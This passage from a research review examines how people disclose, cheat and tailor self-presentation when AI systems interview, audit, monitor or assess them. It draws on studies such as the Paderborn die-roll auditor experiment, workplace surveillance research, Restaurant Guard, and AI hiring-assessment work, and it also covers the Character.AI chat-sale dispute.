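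The topic and the choice of measure seem the most likely explanations, although the 2025 result could also be partly due to chance, since the study had only 22 participants. To test this directly, researchers could tell some participants that a chatbot is a human and others that it is a machine, then ask each person about either neutral or embarrassing matters. Some questions should have answers that researchers can check with the participants' permission, such as whether they failed a course. If embarrassment explains why people disclose more to machines, participants should give longer answers about hobbies to the "human" and admit more failures to the machine.

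### AI interviewers compared with human ones

Some evidence comes from research interviews conducted by language models, which ask their own follow-up questions. In *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026), 41 university students had a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small AI model. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but students wrote roughly 65% more to the AI.

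This doesn't show that they were more open with the AI, because it asked more than twice as many questions. The average answer to the AI must have been at most about 83% as long as the average answer to a person. The difference in answer length was not significant after correction for multiple tests. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes a platform for such interviews, reports that human interviewers typed their questions much more slowly. In its pilot study, answers to people were slightly more specific (3.8 against 3.5), but chance could explain the difference.

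Only students with the AI skipped questions. They may have felt freer to refuse a machine because doing so isn't rude. An investigator could lose information this way, but can at least see that a question was skipped, whereas a polite evasion may pass for a real answer.

People who dislike an AI's questions may not tell it. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) examined the interviews that participants found least comfortable. Participants who disclosed little were especially uneasy about discussing sensitive topics, such as discrimination, in detail. Many didn't complain to the AI interviewer but mentioned the problem in a survey afterwards. A system that judges comfort from the conversation alone would miss their discomfort.

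In the telephone surveys reported in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI as with a person. Few preferred the AI (none in the first survey and six in the second), so most of this majority felt no difference. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of voice interviewers, suggests using AI for sensitive topics where people might give a human the socially acceptable answer. That suggestion is reasonable given older research on computers, but it still needs testing with current systems and answers that researchers can check.

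Rogers and Carlsen's study is too small to settle the question. With about 20 people in each group, a difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is well above the 0.62 that Weisband and Kiesler found between computers and face-to-face interviews.

### Companions over weeks of use

A companion chatbot is meant to keep a relationship going, while an interview usually ends after one session. California and New York define AI companions as systems that simulate a continuous human-like relationship by asking for and remembering past details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. On Character.AI, one of the best-known services, people talk with invented characters, often for weeks or months.

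Users tell Character.AI's characters intimate things. Chats with characters presented as therapists and physicians cover self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Kentucky alleges in a lawsuit against the company that the product "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", as quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

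An archive of companion chats can't show that the companion caused a disclosure, because nobody knows whether the user would otherwise have told a friend, a diary or no one. Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a disclosure is true. Someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot playing a doctor may be making them up as part of the role-play.

There is little evidence on how honesty changes as people keep using a companion. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients talked repeatedly with a virtual human. Their answers became more socially desirable over time, while those of patients using a text-based system became less so. Perhaps the virtual human came to feel like an acquaintance whose opinion mattered, in which case *m* in the formula would have risen with use. Bradley and colleagues similarly found that human observers had a stronger effect on generosity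 in repeated games.

If companions work the same way, a user might confide freely in the first week and be trying to make a good impression by the tenth. The reverse is also plausible, since someone who never meets disapproval may stop worrying about it. One study of a virtual human in a medical setting can't show which is more common among people who choose a companion for friendship or romance.

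There is no good causal evidence on whether openness with a companion carries over to people. Admitting a problem to a chatbot could be useful practice for telling a partner or doctor. It could also relieve the need to tell anyone else, so the people who could help never find out. Comparing users with non-users won't answer this, because lonely or secretive people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to use a companion or not for several weeks, then measure what they tell other people. Adding a paid die-roll task would show whether their honesty about money had also changed.

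No experiment has established that a companion's agreement makes people cheat more, or that its disapproval makes them cheat less. In 2025, a group of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies with concerns about sycophantic chatbots, meaning ones that agree with or flatter users too readily. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, includes no test of how flattery affects users' honesty.

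The closest evidence comes from Petisca's study, in which a robot's remarks about suspiciously high scores seemed to reduce cheating. The robot received the scores directly from the tablet, but a companion usually knows only what its user chooses to tell it, so a user who wants approval can leave out the worst part. If a companion criticized users for every lie they confessed to, they might stop confessing without lying any less.

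### When someone else may read the chat

In the virtual-interviewer experiment, participants in one group thought that a stranger was listening. One of them said afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." That group also had a higher fear of judgment, which suggests that a human observer can undo part of the benefit of talking to a machine.

When someone reads the answers may also matter. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks questions aloud and the respondent writes the answers on a sheet, then seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will eventually read the sheet. This fits the coin-toss experiment, where students cheated more on the form although the experimenters knew their names and could see their totals later. Someone who will read the answers later seems to affect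 people less than someone who is listening, whether people are tempted to lie for money or to hide something embarrassing.

People can become more cautious with chatbots when something draws their attention to privacy risks. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) gave chatbot users a panel that helped them notice and censor private information. Seven participants said they had become more careful about what they typed, and one had started "removing or faking such data" before sending a prompt. These are self-reports from a small study, and they mostly concern personal details in everyday tasks, not confessions. Faked details are a problem for anyone who relies on chats as evidence, because they are hard to tell from real ones.

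Users have some reason to be careful. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that human reviewers may read chats in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and that the company may report imminent threats to the police. The same year, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

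If people decide what to disclose by weighing how it might hurt them, such a policy should deter only those who know about it and think it applies to them. A rule about threats of violence shouldn't deter someone from admitting that they drink. But if users hear only that "the company reads your chats", the rule may deter far more people than it covers.

### The dispute over Character.AI's chats

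The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' accounts and chat histories. On November 23, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected in court. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and some accounts had risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

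The attorneys general quoted the company's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They argued that the proposed terms wouldn't require the buyer to follow that policy, honor requests to delete data or limit how it used the chats, and would let it pass the chats to another owner without telling users. The company maintained that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

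The court appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman to review the sale. The first known bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI chose it, and its contract named no investors. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog dropped their objections to the bidder after its financial backer was disclosed as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

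Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than 32 million dollars. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling data to a data buyer. It says that the chats are moving with the platform so people can keep using their accounts, that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. Excluding minors' data meets one of the states' main demands, but adults' conversations with "therapist" characters would still go to the new owner. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026.

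Whatever the court decides, the dispute shows a problem that a single-session experiment can't capture. People decide what to disclose based on who they think will read it, but someone else can read a stored chat years later. Someone who trusted the privacy policy in 2024 couldn't have accounted for a 2026 bankruptcy.

The publicity may also have made users more guarded, but no published study has measured this. The company's records could show whether people wrote less about their health after the sale made the news, compared with users of a similar service over the same weeks. Researchers would have to follow the same accounts throughout and count those that closed. Otherwise, if the most worried users left, the news could seem to have had no effect.

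## AI that checks reports and monitors work

People can safely lie to a chatbot or an online form if nobody checks their answers against the facts, but a growing number of organizations use software to check them. Tax agencies use algorithms to pick out suspicious returns, and employers track what staff do on company computers. Such systems should deter cheating by raising the risk of getting caught, but people who resent the monitoring may feel less bound by the rules.

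### A die-roll task with an auditor

In December 2023, Protte and Mir Djawadi added an auditor to a version of the die-roll task for 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn and reported the number on a computer. At the end of each of the ten sessions, one randomly chosen student could win 15 euros times the number they had reported. Everyone else received 7.50 euros.

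The students didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards were 2s. After each session the researchers counted the cards left in the urn and confirmed that virtually everyone had drawn a 2. They could therefore identify each cheater, which the original task doesn't allow.

The auditor examined only the winner's report, in two steps. The first was to draw a number from 1 to 10 and check the winner's card if the number was no higher than the report. A report of *r* therefore had a chance of *r*/10 of triggering a check. If the card showed a different number, *a*, the auditor drew another number from 1 to *r* and imposed a penalty if it was higher than *a*. For an overstated report, the chance of that is (*r* − *a*)/*r*. The overall chance of a penalty is

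*r*/10 × (*r* − *a*)/*r* = (*r* − *a*)/10.

The risk depended only on the size of the lie, so reporting a 2 as a 4 was as risky as reporting a 3 as a 5. A penalized winner received 7.50 euros times the true number, half the payment for an honest report. The table shows what a winner who drew a 2 could expect.

| Report | Payoff without a penalty | Chance of a penalty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
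| 2 (honest) | 30 euros | 0% | 30 euros |
| 3 | 45 euros | 10% | 42 euros |
| 4 | 60 euros | 20% | 51 euros |
| 5 | 75 euros | 30% | 57 euros |
| 6 | 90 euros | 40% | 60 euros |

Reporting a 6 doubled the expected payoff from 30 to 60 euros (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15 = 60). Honesty would have paid equally well if the chance of a penalty for that report had been 80%, or if a penalized winner had to pay 60 euros of their own money.

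But each further step up added less. Going from 5 to 6 added only 3 euros on average but raised the chance of a penalty from 30% to 40%, so a slightly cautious cheater might stop at 5. Partial cheating in this experiment can be a sensible gamble, even for someone who doesn't care about looking suspicious. The stakes were also smaller than they seem, because only one of about 17 students in each session won, so the extra 30 euros was worth less than 2 euros before the draw.

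Protte and Mir Djawadi divided the students into four groups. The auditor was either an experimenter who drew numbered balls from urns or a computer program that displayed animations of data processing. Two groups read the full rules, while the other two learned only that the auditor would decide whether to check the card and, after a mismatch, whether to reduce the payoff. The true odds were the same for everyone.

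| Auditor and rules | People | Honest | Partial cheating | Full cheating | Average overstatement among cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, disclosed | 48 | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 2.26 |
| Machine, disclosed | 41 | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% | 2.40 |
| Human, hidden | 43 | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% | 3.06 |
| Machine, hidden | 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% | 3.73 |

When students knew the rules, they cheated about as often with the machine as with the human. The margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points, so the machine could have reduced or increased cheating considerably, although Protte and Mir Djawadi treat the similar rates as one of their clearer findings.

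When the rules were hidden, 18 of 38 students reported a 6 to the machine, compared with 9 of 43 to the human. The gap is 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points and a p-value of about .02 on an exact test. The share of students who cheated at all did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = .435). The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in how much cheaters claimed than in how many people cheated.

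The researchers' main test compares the size of the lies among cheaters only (p = .044 for the two groups with hidden rules), which leaves 22 people in one group and 17 in the other. Leaving out honest students can mislead, because if hidden rules frighten timid students into honesty, the remaining cheaters will be bolder on average even if nobody tells a bigger lie. But the result holds when honest students are included (p = .030). Averaged over everyone, claims were about 32 euros too high with the machine and hidden rules, compared with 16 to 18 euros in the other groups.

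The study has other limitations. The researchers did not preregister it, and the group with the machine and hidden rules came from only two sessions, so one unusual session could have affected about half of that group's data. In the machine groups, a person still looked at the winner's card, which probably made the machine seem more like a human auditor. This is more likely to have hidden a difference between the two than to have created one.

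### Why hidden rules could lead to bigger lies

A student who doesn't know the rules might assume that every lie is equally risky. Let *q* be the chance of a penalty for any false report, and suppose that the penalty again leaves 15 euros. A student who drew a 2 and reports a higher number *r* can then expect

15*r*(1 − *q*) + 15*q*.

The expected payoff from lying rises with *r*, so if lying pays at all, the biggest lie pays most. Reporting a 6 pays more than honesty when 90 − 75*q* > 30, which means *q* is below 80%. Students who guess that the risk is below 80% should report a 6, those who guess that it is higher should be honest, and nobody should report a 4. The results with the machine were close to this, with 16 students being honest, 18 reporting a 6 and only 4 choosing something in between.

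Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that students used a similar all-or-nothing strategy, but this doesn't explain why hiding the rules raised full cheating by about 8 points with the human auditor and about 38 with the machine. Students may have expected a person to forgive small lies and a program to treat every mismatch alike. They did think that humans use more discretion, but this belief didn't predict how much cheaters overstated.

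Social-image cost could explain why students told bigger lies to the machine when the rules were hidden. But it should also have produced a difference when the rules were disclosed, unless knowing the odds made students focus on the gamble. Students also considered humans more error-prone, and cheaters who faced the auditor they considered more error-prone overstated by about 0.75 more, which should have led to bigger lies to the human. None of these explanations fits all four groups, so the difference between human and machine needs to be replicated before anyone designs an audit system around it.

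Protte and Mir Djawadi recommend that organizations explain how their automated checks work. Where rules are complex or ambiguous, they suggest returning the checks to humans if the savings from reduced cheating cover the cost. The case for disclosure is stronger than the case for human auditors, because hiding the machine's rules has a larger effect than whether the auditor is a human or a machine.

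However, the effect of disclosure probably depends on the rules being disclosed. These rules showed students that bigger lies were riskier, which gave them a reason to cheat less. If an agency that checks one return in a hundred disclosed that rate, it would reveal that lying is nearly safe. Clear rules can also show people how much they can get away with, and partial cheating was two to four times as common when students knew the rules. An agency could explain which records it compares and that larger discrepancies receive more scrutiny, without publishing the exact odds. This might preserve much of the benefit, but the experiment didn't test it.

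### Resentment of algorithmic surveillance

The students in Paderborn faced only one check of one number, but workers may be monitored all day, and how they feel about it could affect how they behave. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared reactions to AI and human surveillance in four experiments.

In two of them, students joined a video call and thought up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told some students that a research assistant was monitoring their work and others that an AI was. The "AI" was really an account the researchers had set up called "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Students then worked alone on attractions for their park.

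In the first of these experiments, with 157 students, 31% of those under AI surveillance criticized the monitoring when asked for feedback, compared with 7% of those under human surveillance. They also came up with fewer attractions (6.1 versus 8.4). The human assistant had delivered the message in person, while the AI's message was written. Schlund and Zitek removed that difference in the next experiment, with 117 students, and again found more criticism (12% versus none) and fewer ideas (6.2 versus 7.7) under AI surveillance.

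Schlund and Zitek argue that people resist algorithmic surveillance because it makes them feel less free to act as they choose. The students did report less autonomy with the AI, and those who reported less autonomy were more likely to criticize the monitoring. But autonomy did not predict how many ideas they produced, so something else must explain the drop in performance. Students may also have criticized the research assistant's monitoring less partly out of politeness, because complaints could hurt the assistant's feelings. Their dislike of the two kinds of monitoring may therefore have been more similar than their comments suggest.

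Neither experiment measured cheating. Neither had a group without surveillance, so they can't show whether people work worse under AI surveillance than under none. The closest measure to cheating comes from another of the four experiments, in which 107 people recalled being monitored by a person and by AI. They reported a stronger wish to resist the AI than the person, on a scale that included trying to "game" the monitoring.

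Raveendhran and Fast (2021) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*. In five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about negative judgment. The purpose of the tracking may explain the conflict. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call center that analyzed their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them developmental feedback. People expected less autonomy with an algorithm than with a human when the purpose was evaluation (2.49 versus 2.85 on a seven-point scale), but the difference disappeared when the purpose was feedback.

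This fits the evidence that people disclose more to machines when they fear embarrassment. A program that only helps them improve spares them a human's judgment. But when the result affects their pay or job, they may worry more about whether the program understands the circumstances. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) likewise argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* that the loss of context affects whether workers comply with, alter or resist algorithmic surveillance. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, three times, but such a survey can't firmly establish what causes resistance.

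Adding a human supervisor may not remove resentment of AI monitoring. *Let Me Check on You* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,172 Dutch adults evaluated imaginary workplaces that were identical except for their safety monitoring. They expected less job satisfaction and less meaningful work with AI monitoring than with human supervisors, and combining the two did not improve these expectations. They thought AI monitoring was as effective as human supervision but showed less respect for workers' privacy and dignity.

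The Dutch experiment measured perceived job quality rather than conduct, so it can't show whether workers would break more safety rules. But if people see AI as more intrusive than a human supervisor and no more effective, replacing the supervisor with AI could make workers more resentful without deterring more violations.

### Do monitored workers break more rules?

*Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes two studies of employee misconduct that Chase Thiel, a researcher at the University of Wyoming, conducted with several colleagues. In a survey of about 100 employees, monitored workers were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. In an experiment with 200 American employees, those told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat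 on a series of tasks.

Thiel's team concluded that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct and shift the responsibility to whoever is watching them. In the earlier formula, this would reduce the damage cheating does to self-image. This effect could outweigh deterrence if people don't expect the surveillance to catch that kind of cheating. EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules* reports that the team also found that fair treatment reduces the loss of responsibility.

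The experiment is more informative than the survey because employers have more reason to monitor workplaces where people already steal or loaf. The survey asked about monitoring in general, and Thiel told Brink News that the misconduct in his research ranged from sabotage and theft to lateness. Such a broad measure can't show whether monitoring reduced the conduct it covered while other misconduct increased.

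*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. Electronic monitoring was correlated with slightly more misconduct at work (0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). A correlation of that size means the average monitored worker reports more misconduct than about 57% of unmonitored workers. Monitoring was also correlated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and more stress (0.11), but had almost no relationship with performance (−0.01).

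The misconduct estimate comes from only 11 samples with 2,815 people, and all of them measured misconduct through reports by workers or their colleagues. Only one of the studies took place in a laboratory, so the estimate can't show that monitoring causes misconduct. The true correlations also vary a lot across settings, with a standard deviation that Siegel and colleagues estimate at 0.16. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, monitoring would go with less misconduct in about 29% of settings.

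The team also left out studies of electronic monitoring of hand-washing in hospitals, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behavior and most jobs have many parts. That choice is reasonable for a study of work in general, but a monitor should deter people most when it measures exactly the act that matters. The meta-analysis may therefore be of little use for judging systems that check one kind of report.

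Monitoring can also interfere with other ways of encouraging honesty. *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found in an experiment that telling gig workers about the organization's values, such as an ethics code, reduced misconduct. This effect largely disappeared when workers also learned that they were being monitored. Burbano and Chiles propose that monitoring made workers feel less trusted, though they describe the evidence for this as suggestive. The same pattern could also arise if monitoring had already stopped the misconduct that the values would have prevented.

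Two studies of drivers seem to show that algorithmic control encourages misconduct. An earlier version of the paper by Protte and Mir Djawadi summarizes both. Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from a ride-hailing platform and found that more intensive monitoring of drivers' work was associated with more misconduct toward customers. Liu and colleagues (2021) found that Uber drivers took more profitable detours than taxi drivers during surge pricing, when high demand raises Uber's fares, even though Uber could track its drivers more closely.

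Surge pricing may explain the second result without any resentment among drivers, because each extra mile earns them more when fares are high. Closer tracking also deters drivers only if someone acts on what it records, and a passenger who doesn't know the city may not complain about a detour. A platform might also tighten monitoring because drivers were already behaving badly. These studies show that tracking alone doesn't guarantee honesty, but they don't establish that it makes drivers less honest.

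### Theft in restaurants

The best evidence for deterrence in the workplace comes from American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) examined about two years of records from 392 restaurants in five chains that installed a program called Restaurant Guard. Waiters can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and then canceling the sale, or by moving an item to someone else's bill after the first customer has paid for it. The program searched the sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the employees involved.

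The restaurants installed the program at different times, mainly depending on when the vendor's team could reach them. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare changes at restaurants that had just installed it with changes over the same weeks at those that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the restaurants would otherwise have followed similar trends. That is plausible here because the schedule didn't depend on how much theft each restaurant had.

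Identifiable theft fell by 24 dollars a week per restaurant, or 22%. The reduction grew from 7 dollars in the first month to 48 in the third. Employees with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but the researchers found a similar reduction when they followed individual workers over time. Dismissals shortly after a report seem to have been rare. Most of the improvement therefore came from people who stayed and stole less, and the published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

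Recorded theft may have fallen more than real theft, because servers could have learned which tricks the program recognized and switched to others. But total revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, so a large shift to other ways of stealing customers' payments is unlikely. Food stolen from the storeroom wouldn't appear in either the theft or the revenue figure.

The increase in revenue is more than 100 times the fall in identifiable theft. Some of the increase may come from a drop in theft that the program never flagged, since it reported only cases too obvious for a server to defend. Pierce and colleagues also argue that servers worked harder at selling once they could steal less, because bigger bills earn bigger tips. Tips rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 14.8% of the bill, which suggests slightly better service. Employees in jobs without tips or commission would have less reason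 to make up lost income by selling more.

Restaurant Guard searched for known patterns and would not count as advanced AI today. It also sent its reports to a human manager, so servers may have feared embarrassment as well as punishment. The study therefore supports automated checking combined with human follow-up, but doesn't show what the checking would achieve alone.

### When deterrence outweighs resentment

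Monitoring should reduce a particular kind of misconduct when

increase in detection risk × penalty > fall in self-image and social-image costs.

The employee considering a false 40-dollar taxi claim expects a penalty of 50 dollars on average from the checking program. Suppose she resents the program so much that her self-respect deters her only as much as a 5-dollar penalty would, down from 15 dollars. The total deterrent is still 55 dollars, more than the 40 she would gain, so she tells the truth.

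Her office also has a supply cupboard that the program doesn't cover. She could take home a 12-dollar pack of paper without any risk, but until now she has valued her self-respect at 15 dollars, so she has left the paper alone. Once that value falls to 5 dollars, she takes it. If she takes four packs for every false taxi claim that the program prevents, the company loses more than it saves, even though the program appears to work in its records.

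This account is consistent with both the restaurant result and Thiel's. Restaurant Guard searched for specific acts and produced evidence managers could use. General surveillance may cause the same resentment without making any particular act much riskier. Pierce and colleagues cite a call-center experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002) that had an intermediate result. A higher chance of an audit reduced invented donation reports, but only among some workers.

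Monitoring can shift misconduct elsewhere even when people don't resent being watched, because they look for other ways to get what they want. Siegel and colleagues note that monitoring office computers has become less useful against personal internet use, since employees can use their phones instead. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, some workers tap a key now and then while reading a book, much as the Spanish students seemed to pretend to work in front of their classmates.

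Monitoring can shift misconduct to something that isn't monitored and does more harm. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which truck drivers under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. One plausible reason is that they drove faster to finish within the limit. A company that looked only at recorded hours would conclude that safety had improved.

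But monitoring one kind of misconduct doesn't always shift it elsewhere. Pierce and colleagues cite a study in which teachers with monitored attendance did not neglect other parts of their work, and another in which extra policing did not move crime to nearby areas. However, they also cite studies of corruption in which blocking one kind of misconduct increased others. People are probably more likely to switch when another method is easy and almost as rewarding. In the restaurants, the easiest alternative may have been to sell more drinks, which also helped the employer.

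The effects of monitoring may also change over time. Cornelius König, who worked on Siegel's meta-analysis, told Scientific American that workers often improve briefly and then return to their routines. In the restaurants, however, theft kept falling over the first three months. Managers received a new report every week, so servers may have gradually learned that someone was noticing. Workers who break a rule and see nothing happen could instead learn that no one notices.

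How workers interpret monitoring may also matter. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork, described in Scientific American, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20% after they were allowed to turn off monitoring software without being told why, but not when they were told that they had earned this freedom through good work. The software and the freedom to turn it off were the same in both cases. The result concerns productivity, not honesty, but it suggests that trust can sometimes replace part of the control that monitoring provides, if employers explain why they are giving it.

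Newer AI can monitor much more of a worker's day. In 2026, Burger King announced a headset assistant that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Wider monitoring leaves fewer undetected ways to cheat, but it also gives workers more that they may resent. An employer who wants to know the overall effect needs to measure conduct that the AI doesn't record, for example by counting stock or checking a random sample of work by hand. The employer could introduce the system at randomly chosen sites first and take the same measurements at sites with and without it. The comparison would show whether the system reduced misconduct overall or only shifted it to areas the AI doesn't monitor.

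## AI that evaluates people or sets their rules

When people want to make a good impression, what they show an evaluator depends partly on what they think will impress it. Suppose the employee with the taxi claim applies for a promotion, and the form asks for her greatest strength. She is good with figures and also good at calming angry customers. If she thinks software will score the form, she may choose figures, which would give the company a different picture of her even though she hasn't lied.

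### Presenting oneself to an algorithm

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of 13,342 people in total. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI, rather than a human, to assess them. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect and attribute it to a common belief that AI values analysis more than emotion or intuition. The belief may be wrong, since an employer can have an AI score applicants on empathy.

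Most of the studies asked people to imagine an application, but the fourth had real consequences. The researchers told 2,000 online workers that they might qualify for an exclusive pool of research participants. At least three days later, 1,789 of them completed the application. A randomly chosen half read that a "qualified algorithm" would assess them, and the other half read that a "qualified person" would. Everyone then ranked eight attributes by how accurately each described them. Four suggested analytical ability and four suggested intuition, and people in an earlier test had found them about equally favorable.

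The positions of the four analytical attributes in each ranking add up to between 10 (the top four places) and 26 (the bottom four). The median total was 16 for participants facing the algorithm and 18 for those facing the person, a difference equal to moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one facing the algorithm would have the more analytical ranking about 56% of the time.

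It's hard to say whether any of these people were dishonest. Anyone who knowingly ranked an attribute higher to suit the algorithm gave a slightly false answer in the hope of gain. But few people know exactly how their own traits rank, and thinking about an algorithm may just remind them of their analytical side. Researchers can't check these answers against a true value, as they could with the cards in the Paderborn urn.

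Two more experiments tested whether beliefs about AI cause the effect. In one, some participants first wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then ranked themselves as about as analytical as people facing a human did. In the other, participants read that it is wrong to think algorithms can't process emotions, and wrote down why an algorithm might focus on emotions. They presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human did.

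This is good evidence that beliefs matter, but it has weaknesses. Roughly a fifth of the people who were given a writing task dropped out, compared with about 3% of the others, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The instructions in the second experiment also came close to telling people which answer to give.

Adding a human reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the last study, the median score was 18 with an algorithm alone, 20 with a person alone and 19 when an algorithm handled the first stages and a person made the final decision.

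### Who gets selected

In one study, 1,138 people described how they approach tasks in two surveys at least four days apart. Average analytical scores on a seven-point scale were 5.85 among those who expected an AI to assess them in the first survey, 5.60 among those who expected a human to, and 5.42 among those who expected no assessment. People also adjusted their answers for a human, but less than half as much as for an AI.

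Everyone in the second survey expected either an AI or a human assessor, so by the end 390 people had faced one of each. They averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. For a hypothetical job that required a score above 6, Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27% of participants would be hired only if an AI assessed them.

No employer made these decisions, and the figure overstates what the assessor changed. People answer the same questions differently on different days, and when the cut-off is near the average, small changes in score can change whether they pass. A rough estimate from the published averages and spread, assuming normally distributed scores, is that about 50% of people would pass with the AI and 31% with the human, a gap of 19 points. Some 12% would pass only with the human. Even if the assessor made no difference, about 20% would pass the first time and fail the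 second.

The effect on hiring also depends on how the employer chooses. An employer who hires the ten top scorers would still hire the same ten people if everyone's score rose equally. The choice would change only if some applicants adjusted more than others. The researchers tested more than a dozen personal characteristics that might predict who adjusts more, and only age was statistically significant, with younger people adjusting more (p = .030). With so many tests, that result could be due to chance.

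Evidence from real applications is weaker. On the freelance platform Upwork, 278 people applied for one of two identical jobs. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human recruiter (4.41 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical, p = .042). The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, and the question asked applicants to describe themselves to "convince" the assessor.

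They also surveyed 1,421 people who had completed a hiring company's game-based tests. The more applicants suspected that an algorithm was involved, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior, although the correlation was only 0.12. The company's software doesn't use AI, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works. People may therefore change their behavior because they think an AI is evaluating them, even when none is.

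The school advises organizations to disclose the criteria their AI uses, audit the results and warn recruiters that applicants may behave differently when AI assesses them. Disclosure should correct applicants' mistaken guesses about the criteria, but it probably won't stop them from tailoring their answers. Participants presented themselves as more intuitive when they had reason to think the algorithm might value intuition.

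De Bellis draws a much broader conclusion in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025): "We become what we believe AI wants to see". The studies measured how people described themselves in short surveys and applications, so they don't show that anyone became more analytical.

### Writing for a machine grader

People can tailor their work as well as their self-descriptions. For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 Americans in November 2024 to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. Participants knew a grader would score the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. The researchers told 105 participants that the grader was ChatGPT and 103 that it was a graduate student.

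Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned an extra dollar. The number of bonuses was fixed, so people couldn't expect to earn more just because one grader was more lenient.

Captions written for ChatGPT averaged 251 characters and took 85 seconds, while those written for the human averaged 229 characters and took 94 seconds. Both ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption. The table's last column is a rough calculation based on the finding that an extra 100 characters added about one point to the students' grades and half a point to ChatGPT's.

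| Who graded (scale of 0 to 9) | Captions for the human | Captions for ChatGPT | Difference | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 | −0.27 | about −0.38 |
| Graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 | +0.10 | about −0.12 |

The students gave slightly higher grades to the captions for ChatGPT, but only because those captions were longer. At equal length, both kinds of grader preferred the captions for the human. The researchers estimated that quality fell by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and method.

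Adjusting for length helps explain what people did, but it can mislead an employer, because the grader affected how much people wrote and the employer got the extra text. A company would conclude that its captions had become slightly better if it trusted the students' grades, but worse if it trusted ChatGPT's. Either way, it could conclude that people wrote more text, of lower quality for its length.

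Almog and colleagues suggest that people expected a human grader to prefer shorter, more polished captions. If so, those people were wrong, because length raised the grades given by students about twice as much as those given by ChatGPT. Praise from a human may also have mattered more, since participants with a human grader said that a high score made them happier, regardless of the money, than participants with ChatGPT as their grader did (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale).

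The employer also has to consider the cost of grading all the captions, which was $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the three students. That saving outweighs a modest loss of quality unless each caption is valuable.

### Outside tools and the paid question

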